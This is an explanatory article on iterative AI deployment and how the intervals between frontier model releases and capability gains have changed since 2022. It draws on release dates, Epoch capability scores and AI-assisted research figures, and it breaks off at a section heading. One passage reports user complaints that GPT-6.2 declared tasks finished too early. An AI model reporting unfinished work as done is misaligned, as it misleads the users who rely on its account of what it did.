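# The shortening interval between frontier AI releases and the time left to learn from each one

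## What is iterative deployment, and what is each release supposed to teach?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of AI models to the public, each somewhat stronger than the last, so that the developer and everyone else can learn from one model before the next arrives. OpenAI is its best-known defender and presents it as a safety measure that lets people discover a model's faults while the model is still weak enough for mistakes to do limited harm. The argument assumes there is time to notice what a model does in use, work out why, and change something before a stronger model makes the lesson outdated. The gaps between releases have shortened since 2022, so it matters how long each of those steps takes.

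### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company. The developer can run the model on its own servers and offer access through an app or a programming interface (API), or it can publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. The choice affects what the developer can learn. On its own servers, the developer can watch how people use the model, change it or switch it off, but it loses most of that control over downloaded copies.

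Training has two main phases. Pretraining is the long first run on a very large body of data. For example, the language model in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Post-training is shorter and comes afterwards. It shapes the model's behaviour and skills, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in training, and it may differ from the version released to the public. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before release. The developer reports those tests, and the safeguards it has added, in a document called a system card.

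Developers present some models as a new generation (GPT-5, GPT-6) and others as point releases, which update or extend a generation (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5). The release interval, the number of days from one release to the next, depends on whether point releases count.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld it because the company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released a much smaller version instead, called the decision an experiment it was unsure about, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

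In May 2019, OpenAI named its approach "staged release" and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage for people to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects. It released GPT-2 in four sizes about three months apart: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the process, states that the gaps were meant for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew.

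Some of that analysis did change the company's mind. In August OpenAI reported a survey by Cornell University researchers in which 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% doesn't measure the model's unaided output. OpenAI said that research of this kind made it more cautious. By November the Cornell group had compared the model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

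That evidence came from private access rather than public use, however. The Cornell researchers could score the full model because OpenAI had shared it with them. The main finding from public use of the smaller versions was that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Detecting machine-written text was still a problem at the end of the nine months. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy to work, and that existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. In November its own detector was about 95% accurate.

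By August 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated the model, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release had achieved much, because the model was so easy to copy, though she thought the precedent might be useful. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model himself, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI still completed the staged release, partly to give other developers a full example of one.

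### From an experiment to a principle

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the general case for iterative deployment in his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without real-world experience. He therefore thought it better to deploy weaker systems first and learn from them, so that humanity faces fewer situations in which it has only one chance to get things right. He wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He also argued that a gradual transition lets people experience the technology, lets governments regulate it, and allows society and AI to "co-evolve" while the stakes are relatively low.

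Deployment can empower malicious actors, disrupt the economy or accelerate an unsafe race, and Altman said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if these harms came to outweigh the benefits. The pace of releases was also part of his argument from the beginning. He thought a slower transition to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe, and that slowing down might be important just to give society time to adapt, even if the technical problems didn't require it.

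Two years later, in early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treated the idea as a principle. It contrasts two views of progress. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers can learn little about it from today's models, and can only practise by treating them with more caution than they need. If progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now held the second view, and concluded that deployment helps safety. It conceded that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and foresaw cases in which it would restrict a model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that the approach suits the company's commercial strategy, which is a reason to check the argument carefully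 but not to think it false.

The 2025 statement used GPT-2 as its example of the old, overcautious attitude. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on the GPT-2 release and objected. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he replied that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that nobody's caution rested on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. His larger worry was that if OpenAI treats past concerns as alarmist, it will keep shipping until people who raise new ones have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

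The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The February announcement justifies withholding the model by citing specific ways it could be misused, not the prospect of sudden AGI. Some evidence also supports OpenAI's version. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating some. He was describing practice for a later moment, although one can want such practice without expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. And "100%" is too strong for February, when OpenAI had announced no further stages.

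Neither side of the dispute dwelt on another difference between GPT-2's staged release and iterative deployment. OpenAI had already trained the full GPT-2 before the first stage, so what it learned along the way could affect when and to whom it released the larger versions, but not how it had trained them. As Altman and the 2025 statement describe iterative deployment, the lessons are also supposed to shape models that don't exist yet, which is more demanding and takes longer.

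By 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on what people outside the company must do. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, named speed as the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies, noting that societies had millennia to become resilient to fire. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone. He called for mandatory national safety requirements tied to what models can do, and for support of state laws until Congress acts. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman still insisted on building smarter AI but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Some critics doubt that "iterative" still describes the practice.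 David Robinson, a former safety employee, went further and declared the time for trial and error over, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

### The learning loop

Spelled out, the process that these statements rely on has six steps:

1. The developer releases a model, and people put it to uses that the developer didn't foresee.
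2. Someone observes those uses. This may be the developer's own monitoring team, an outside researcher or an annoyed customer.
3. Someone finds a fault, meaning a way in which the model does harm, fails, or gets around its safeguards.
4. Investigators explain the fault. The same bad output could come from the pretraining data, from post-training that rewarded the wrong thing, or from a gap in a filter that sits outside the model.
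5. Engineers devise a remedy and check that it works without breaking something else.
6. The developer applies the remedy, either to the model already running or to the next one.

A lesson can also end in a decision, for example to delay a release or to narrow the group of people who get access.

The second step was weak for GPT-2 because anyone could download the published versions. In May 2019, OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, and one was what experts could infer about "unobservable uses". Running models on the company's own servers largely fixes this and allows quick changes at the sixth step. The fourth step is the easiest to skip. A developer can block a bad output with a filter in an afternoon and never learn what caused it, so the cause may well carry over into the next model.

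Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objects to the loop itself. He told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully mitigated them. Any method that relies on learning from real use carries this risk. Defenders of iterative deployment have to argue that the harm at each stage is small and that developers learn from it before the next, larger stage.

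### Three kinds of learning, and the lag

People learn different things from a release, at different speeds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report on large general-purpose models, says OpenAI hoped to gain time with GPT-2 to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. A slightly broader version of these three categories fits today's frontier models.

Evaluation is learning from deliberate tests. Much of it happens before release, so the results can affect what happens to the model being tested. It still depends on the interval between releases, because tests built for one model may be too easy for the next. OpenAI describes expanding and refining its tests as capabilities grow. Outside testers also need time, as well as some independence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends audits during a staged release and suggests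 that a neutral board choose who gets early access, since auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

Incident analysis starts after something has gone wrong in use. Investigators reconstruct what happened, find the cause and propose a change. Nobody can schedule this kind of learning, and a period without incidents is hard to interpret. In November 2019 there was no known misuse of GPT-2, which could have meant that the model was harmless or that nobody had seen the misuse.

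Public adaptation is how users, schools, employers, courts and legislatures adjust to what a model can do. Of the processes in Altman's argument, it is the one a developer can speed up least. A company can patch its own model overnight, but other people have to take most of the steps in public adaptation, such as passing laws and revising school curricula.

For all three, the quantity to watch is the learning lag, the number of days from a release or an incident until its lesson can change a later model or decision. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on release methods, notes that staged releases have no standard time frame and that substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Developers don't always control how much time they have to learn. According to the same paper, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion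 only as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Suppose that a developer releases a model every *d* days and that a lesson from one of them takes *L* days to learn. The developer will then release ⌈*L*/*d*⌉ − 1 more models before one can use the lesson (the brackets mean rounding up). If the lesson takes 90 days and releases are 90 days apart, that number is zero, so the next model can benefit. If releases are 30 days apart, it is two, and the third model is the first that can benefit. This count is optimistic because it assumes that the developer can still change a model on the day of its release. A lesson about post-training has to arrive before post-training ends, and one about pretraining data may have to wait for the next pretraining run.

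Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and change little each time, though he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. Small changes make a lesson from one model more likely to hold for the next, and they may reveal faults earlier. But at a given pace of progress, releasing twice as often halves both the size of each step and the time between steps. Unless people learn faster, they still take just as long to learn from each release, and developers add just as much capability in the meantime.

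## How much have the intervals between releases shortened since 2022?

How much the intervals have shortened depends on what counts as a release. The average gap between major models from OpenAI and Anthropic, counted together, fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. The gap between new generations fell at OpenAI, from 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to 392 between GPT-5 and GPT-6, but it has not shortened at Anthropic and has shortened only slightly at Google. The time it takes for the best available model to improve by a fixed amount roughly halved in 2024 and has shown no clear trend since.

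Which interval matters depends on who has to learn. An outside group that tests every important model must keep up with releases from all developers combined. An OpenAI engineer who wants to apply lessons from one model to the next has only the time between OpenAI's own releases. A legislature probably cares less about version numbers than about how much the technology changes before a law takes effect.

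The series starts with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. GPT-4 followed 104 days later, on 14 March 2023. But ChatGPT was a chat version of models OpenAI already had, so it is a poor starting point for counting generations. The previous generation was GPT-3, which Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of AI models, dates to 28 May 2020. GPT-4 came out 1,020 days after that.

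### Every major release

The figures of 73 and 18 days come from an animated chart that spread on X on 22 September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released models. According to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the chart covers 42 major models the two companies have released since ChatGPT, excluding the two OpenAI released that day. The report itself counts eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days, close to the chart's figure of 18. Including at least 28 more from ten Chinese developers lowers the average to about six days.

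Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the chart and predicted a new model every day by early 2027, but at the chart's pace that would happen in about 2032. The interval between releases fell from 73 days to 18 in three years, which is two halvings, and reaching one day would take about four more.

Adding companies to a count also shortens the average gap, even if none of them speeds up. If two developers each release a model every 36 days, evenly staggered, the combined gap is 18 days. Segreto (2026, *The Release Clock*) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026, treating models launched together as one release. The combined gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026, which Segreto attributes largely to more companies competing.

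The intervals have also shortened for single companies, though by less. In Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Segreto describes this as a clean halving each year, which fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, whose latest average is about two thirds of the one before. Part of the fall came from companies switching from saving improvements for an annual flagship to shipping point releases, a change they can make only once.

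By other counts, the speed-up may not have continued through 2026. Sullivan (2026), in the business magazine Fast Company, found that Anthropic's gap between flagship releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 days in the second half (up to 22 September), while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51. The time between entirely new flagships changed little at either company. Many of the extra releases were repackaged or cheaper versions of existing flagships. For example, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer GPT-6 Astra's advances for everyday use at a lower price, and Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5.

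OpenAI's figure of 51 days matches the mean of three gaps: 77 days from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, 56 days from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra, and 19 days from Astra to Sol and Luna. Without Sol and Luna, the mean is about 67 days. Excluding these two cheap variants therefore changes OpenAI's figure by three times the change that Sullivan reported.

In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) found no acceleration. Using the catalogue of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, he counted about 20 models a month from the major developers, with a flat trend since November 2025. That count must include many non-flagship models, and a series from November to August is short, but it covers the months when the impression of a rush was strongest.

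| Source | Whose releases | Average days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| 新智元, chart from X | OpenAI and Anthropic pooled | 73 in 2023; 18 in 2026 |
| Segreto | Seven developers pooled | 38 in 2023; 29 in 2024; 14 in 2025; 8 in 2026 to mid-July |
| Segreto | Anthropic alone | 116 in 2024; 55 in 2025; 29 in 2026 |
| Segreto | OpenAI alone | 103 in 2024; 52 in 2025; 35 in 2026 |
| Sullivan | Anthropic flagships | 46 in the first half of 2026; 26 in the second, to September |
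| Sullivan | OpenAI flagships | 46 in the first half of 2026; 51 in the second, to September |
| Tunguz | Models of all sizes from major developers | About 1.5, flat from November 2025 to August 2026 |

The busiest stretch so far came in November 2026. TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, lists eight models in ten days:

- 9 November: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic)
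- 10 November: Gemini 4 Carbon (Google)
- 12 November: Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google)
- 16 November: Qwen4-Max (Alibaba)
- 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI)
- 18 November: Gemini 4 Neon (Google)

Several of these aren't separate advances. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, for organisations that Anthropic has verified. Hydrogen replaces Flash as the name of Google's fast, cheap model, and Neon is slightly worse than Carbon but faster and cheaper per task. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper everyday model. Counting only the strongest generally available model from each of the three American companies leaves three releases over nine days.

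The same three companies had released a similar cluster of models a year earlier. By Epoch AI's dates, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out within twelve days, from 13 to 24 November 2025. The programmer Simon Willison recalls that the widely acknowledged "best" model changed four times that month. Such clusters are hard on outside testers, but the 2026 cluster is weak evidence that anyone had sped up since 2025.

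### One developer's main line

Following a single company's main model removes the effect of pooling. The table includes only releases that changed the whole number in the version, plus Meta's switch from Llama to Muse. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI.

| Developer | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 877 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | 392 |
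| Anthropic | Claude 2 (11 July 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (29 February 2024) | 233 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | 448 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) | 428 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 December 2023) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 December 2024) | 364 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 342 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon (13 October 2026) | 329 |
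| Meta | Llama 4 (5 April 2025) | Muse Spark (8 April 2026) | 368 |

Only OpenAI's interval fell sharply. Google releases a new generation about once a year, with each interval a few weeks shorter than the last. Anthropic took longer over its fourth and fifth generations than over its third. Its fifth generation arguably began with Claude Fable 5, a line above Opus, on 9 June 2026. That would shorten the last gap to 383 days, which is still well above 233.

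Even the halving of OpenAI's interval depends a lot on how the company named its models. In December 2024, between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it released o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers). o1 was a large step up in capability. If OpenAI had sold o1 as GPT-5 and the actual GPT-5 as an update, the two gaps would be 644 and 625 days, so the interval would not have halved.

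The interval between successive versions of a main model, whatever their numbers, depends less on naming. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, excluding the "mini" versions, o3-pro and the more specialised GPT-4.1. The seven gaps between these releases averaged 125 days. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it released GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, and the seven gaps averaged 56 days. The shortest gap was 28 days, which happened twice. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Goldman (2026) said GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4 and called this an extremely fast turnaround, although the release dates, the second in April 2026, were seven weeks apart.

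The gaps between releases in Anthropic's main line also shortened, but less sharply. In 2024 its strongest models were mid-sized ones called Sonnet. Three of them came out in the 448 days between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4, so the average gap was 112 days. From Opus 4 to Opus 5, the six gaps in the Opus line averaged 71 days. Comparing individual pairs of releases can exaggerate the speed-up. Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, about a third of the 186 days between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.1 came out during those 186 days, splitting them into gaps of 75 and 111 days.

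SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) compared annual release rates and concluded that two laboratories were accelerating and three weren't. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled to six a year by the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's had more than doubled to five. Google's was flat until a burst that spring, DeepSeek's was steady and Meta's was zero. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases, but its examples of countable models include GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the analysis measures something close to the main-line gaps above.

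The figure of zero for Meta is wrong unless "frontier model" is defined narrowly. SwiftAlerts in June and Segreto in July both wrote that Meta had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, then Muse Spark 1.1 after 92 days and version 1.2 after another 27. Meta went a year without a major model and then released three in four months, so an average interval would not describe either period accurately.

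Google's releases of cheaper models sped up while its releases of top models slowed down. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which it calls its most capable reasoning model, 264 days later. In between, it released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August. Excluding cheap variants makes a count simpler, but it would miss real advances such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch's index of capability.

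Limited previews also make release dates ambiguous. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July 2026 after a staggered rollout that the US government had requested, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* explains that only "trusted partners" had access at first, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. Carbon went to cyber defenders in late October, before its general release on 10 November. Measuring from first outside access rather than general release gives different intervals, and the partners could start learning from the models before the public could.

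### Ten points of capability

Another approach is to measure how long the best available model takes to improve by a set amount, rather than the time between releases. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes this possible by giving each model a single score, which Epoch AI combines from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI likens an 8-point difference to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

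GPT-4 scores 126.19 in Epoch's edition of 1 September 2026, and the table lists the first model to pass each further ten points. The last row uses the score of 167 that Epoch published for GPT-6 Astra later that month, because the model came out two days after the edition closed.

| ECI score to reach | First model to reach it | Release date | Days for the ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136.19 | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 548 |
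| 146.19 | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| 156.19 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 295 |
| 166.19 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 210 |

The first ten points took a year and a half, and each later ten took seven to ten months. The rise to 295 days and the drop to 210 are too sensitive to one score to interpret. GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.22, which is 0.03 of a point above the mark. Epoch periodically re-estimates all scores as it adds models and benchmarks, and the same model scored 155.85 in the edition used for its July analysis. If it falls below the mark, GPT-5.4, released a month later, replaces it in the table, and the last two intervals become 323 and 182 days.

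Re-estimation can change which model ranks first. In July, Epoch AI ranked GPT-5.5 Pro first with 161.29, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 161.00. By September, Fable 5 was ahead, 162.48 to 161.71. Both gaps are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which is about three points in either direction for a recent model.

With different starting scores, the wait for each 10-point gain appears to be getting longer. Epoch sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, and those two scores stay fixed when the others change. Going from 130 to 140 took 180 days, from 140 to 150 took 233, and from 150 to 160 took 259. Both series show slow progress before the second half of 2024, but they differ throughout the period after that.

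Epoch AI's trend lines fit that reading. The best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At those rates, a ten-point gain takes about 600 days and 260 days respectively. The second line is straight, so it includes no further speed-up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The date and size of the change depend on how the models are divided, but the rate roughly doubles either way.

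The doubling could be a side effect of more frequent releases. If a developer splits one large improvement into three small releases, new records arrive three times as often, but the final model is no better than a single release would have been. The busy period then has more influence on a trend line that gives every record equal weight. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next to get a score for every day, so a month with five records counts no more than a month with none. Epoch then fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data.

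Progress had still sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, a separate index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Two straight lines fit the data best on these measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch points out that the first three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. Progress in other areas may have sped up less.

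The time a model spends at the top of the index is often quoted but is a less useful measure. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after it up to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, which suggests that one company overtook another each time. Epoch's September edition also lists 17 successors to GPT-4, but in eight of those cases OpenAI overtook its own model.

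The time models spend at the top has not become steadily shorter either. Claude 3 Opus led for 40 days in early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo for 34 and GPT-4o for 38. In the September edition, Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June 2026 and still held it on 1 September, after 84 days, the longest stay since o1. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all released models that summer, but none of them set a record. GPT-4's year at the top reflects the size of OpenAI's lead in 2023 more than how often companies released models.

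### The size of each step

Dividing the gain in ECI points by the number of main-line gaps shows whether the average gain per release has shrunk along with the intervals. The OpenAI figures again use the rounded score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Period | Gaps | Average days | Average gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 7 | 125 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 56 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4 | 4 | 112 | 4.1 |
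| Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 6 | 71 | 3.1 |

The improvement from one release to the next is now 25 to 30% smaller at both companies, but the intervals between releases shrank by more, 55% at OpenAI and 36% at Anthropic. Both companies' models have therefore progressed faster over time. During a 90-day study of a model, OpenAI's main line used to gain 2.4 points on average and now gains 3.9. Anthropic's average gain over 90 days rose from 3.3 points to 3.9.

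The averages combine steps of very different sizes. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 was only 0.3 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, whereas GPT-6 Astra gained about six points on GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.6 gained five points on its predecessor and Opus 4.7 only one. Tunguz sees the same unevenness on another index, with a jump of three points or more about every three and a half months and smaller steps in between. A test showing that old safeguards still work after a small step therefore doesn't show that they will work after the next one. Version numbers are also a poor guide to the size of a step, since GPT-5.2 improved more on GPT-5.1 than Opus 4.8 did on Opus 4.7, and about as much as Opus 5 did on Opus 4.8.

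The Decoder describes the jumps between successive leaders as faster but smaller since GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. They are smaller only in comparison with o1-mini and o1, which made the two largest jumps between records in Epoch's September edition, at more than six points each. Before them, the four records of early 2024 each added between 0.3 and 1.2 points. The median jump has been about two points in 2025 and slightly less in 2026, but the records are too few and the scores too uncertain to call that a decline.

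Developers now make some improvements, such as lower costs, that capability scores don't measure. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also promises better results with fewer output tokens, the pieces of text by which developers charge. A cheaper model can change how people use AI more than a slightly stronger one, because tasks that were too expensive to hand over become affordable. People may therefore need separate time to learn from a cheaper variant, even if it can do nothing new.

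Early users of GPT-6.2 were less impressed than the benchmarks suggested they would be. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported complaints about unproductive loops, tasks the model declared finished too early, and confusing answers. OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those reviewers spent part of their time learning about a version the public never got.

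The best-supported finding is that OpenAI and Anthropic each update their main models more often than they did in 2023 and 2024. By the dates above, Anthropic's release rate rose about 60% and OpenAI's slightly more than doubled, while Segreto's broader count shows a three- to fourfold increase. The evidence that capability began growing faster is nearly as strong, though the change happened around 2024 and may be weaker outside programming and mathematics. There is much less evidence that the time between new generations has generally shortened, or that releases kept accelerating through 2026. When OpenAI's releases were 125 days apart on average, a lesson that took 90 days to learn could be applied to the next model. With gaps of 56 days, one more model comes out before the lesson is learned.

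## Why do developers release models so often?

Developers release models often because they can now improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, and because they lose customers and investors if they wait while rivals keep releasing. The technical change made short gaps possible, but competition has more influence on the exact date, including whether a nearly finished model ships this week or next month. AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building their successors, but there is little evidence so far that this explains the faster releases.

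### One base, several releases

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, facts and code but isn't yet a useful assistant. The developer can save that base model and start post-training from it repeatedly. Two months after a release, for example, engineers can post-train the same base model on better tasks and ship the result as a point release.

Developers can also make smaller versions of a model. In distillation, as NDTV explains, a large "teacher" model trains a smaller, faster "student". Quantising a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed GPT-6 Astra after 19 days, and Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reported that OpenAI trained them with methods similar to Astra's. This suggests how much work a developer can reuse, though it doesn't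 prove that Sol and Luna share Astra's base.

Pretraining a frontier base model usually occupies a large cluster of computers for months, because the model trains on trillions of words. Before that, engineers collect the data and try out designs at a small scale. Post-training starts from a model that already has the knowledge from pretraining and uses far fewer examples, so a team can test a change and try again within weeks. These durations are rough, since developers seldom publish their schedules, and a big post-training run can take much longer.

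In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it could deploy better models "more often than ever" because advances in reasoning unlocked new capabilities with less training. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), added that some improvements needed no major new training run. OpenAI's main-line releases did become more frequent after GPT-5, which came out four months later.

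Later releases from the same base can also be easier to approve. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises a model below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities, the framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the new model unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. OpenAI also expected that most releases might need few new safeguards.

Some point releases, however, involve more than post-training. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that GPT-5.2 included improvements to pretraining, and that OpenAI had worked on it "for many months", although it came out less than a month after GPT-5.1. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), Fidji Simo, then the company's head of applications, said that OpenAI works on several versions at a time. If each version takes six months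 and three teams start two months apart, the company can release every two months without developing any version faster. But when one version comes out, the next two are already under way, so their teams can't build in its lessons from the start.

### AI that helps to build AI

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August, according to 新智元. Sullivan adds that by August Claude took part in more than 90% of the work. Until June, AI agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than human staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day.

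These figures, which 新智元 presents as the reason releases have become so frequent, measure activity rather than time saved. An agent may achieve much less in a day than a researcher, and writing code is only part of the job. If coding takes up 30% of the time needed to produce a model and AI halves the coding time, the total falls by 15%, because training runs and outside tests take as long as before.

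The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that AI-led research is shortening the gaps. The gaps between OpenAI's releases had already shortened in late 2025, and in February 2026 Claude still led almost none of Anthropic's research. Epoch AI's trend for the best models has stayed roughly straight since September 2024, including the months in which the share of research Claude led rose to 26%. Work that Claude led in August may only affect later models, so a larger effect could still come. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The company has reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

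Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, proposed a test: if AI can improve AI even slightly, the companies with that ability should release models faster over time. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI, and SwiftAlerts compared release rates to check. It found that only those two were accelerating, which fits his idea, but competition would explain the result equally well, because both companies want the same business customers and are preparing to sell shares to the public. In Sullivan's article, Arnal Dayaratna of the research company IDC questioned whether developers were seeing real self-improvement yet. He attributed any acceleration to a better understanding of what the market wants and to pressure from developers of open models.

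### Two developers and four weeks of testing

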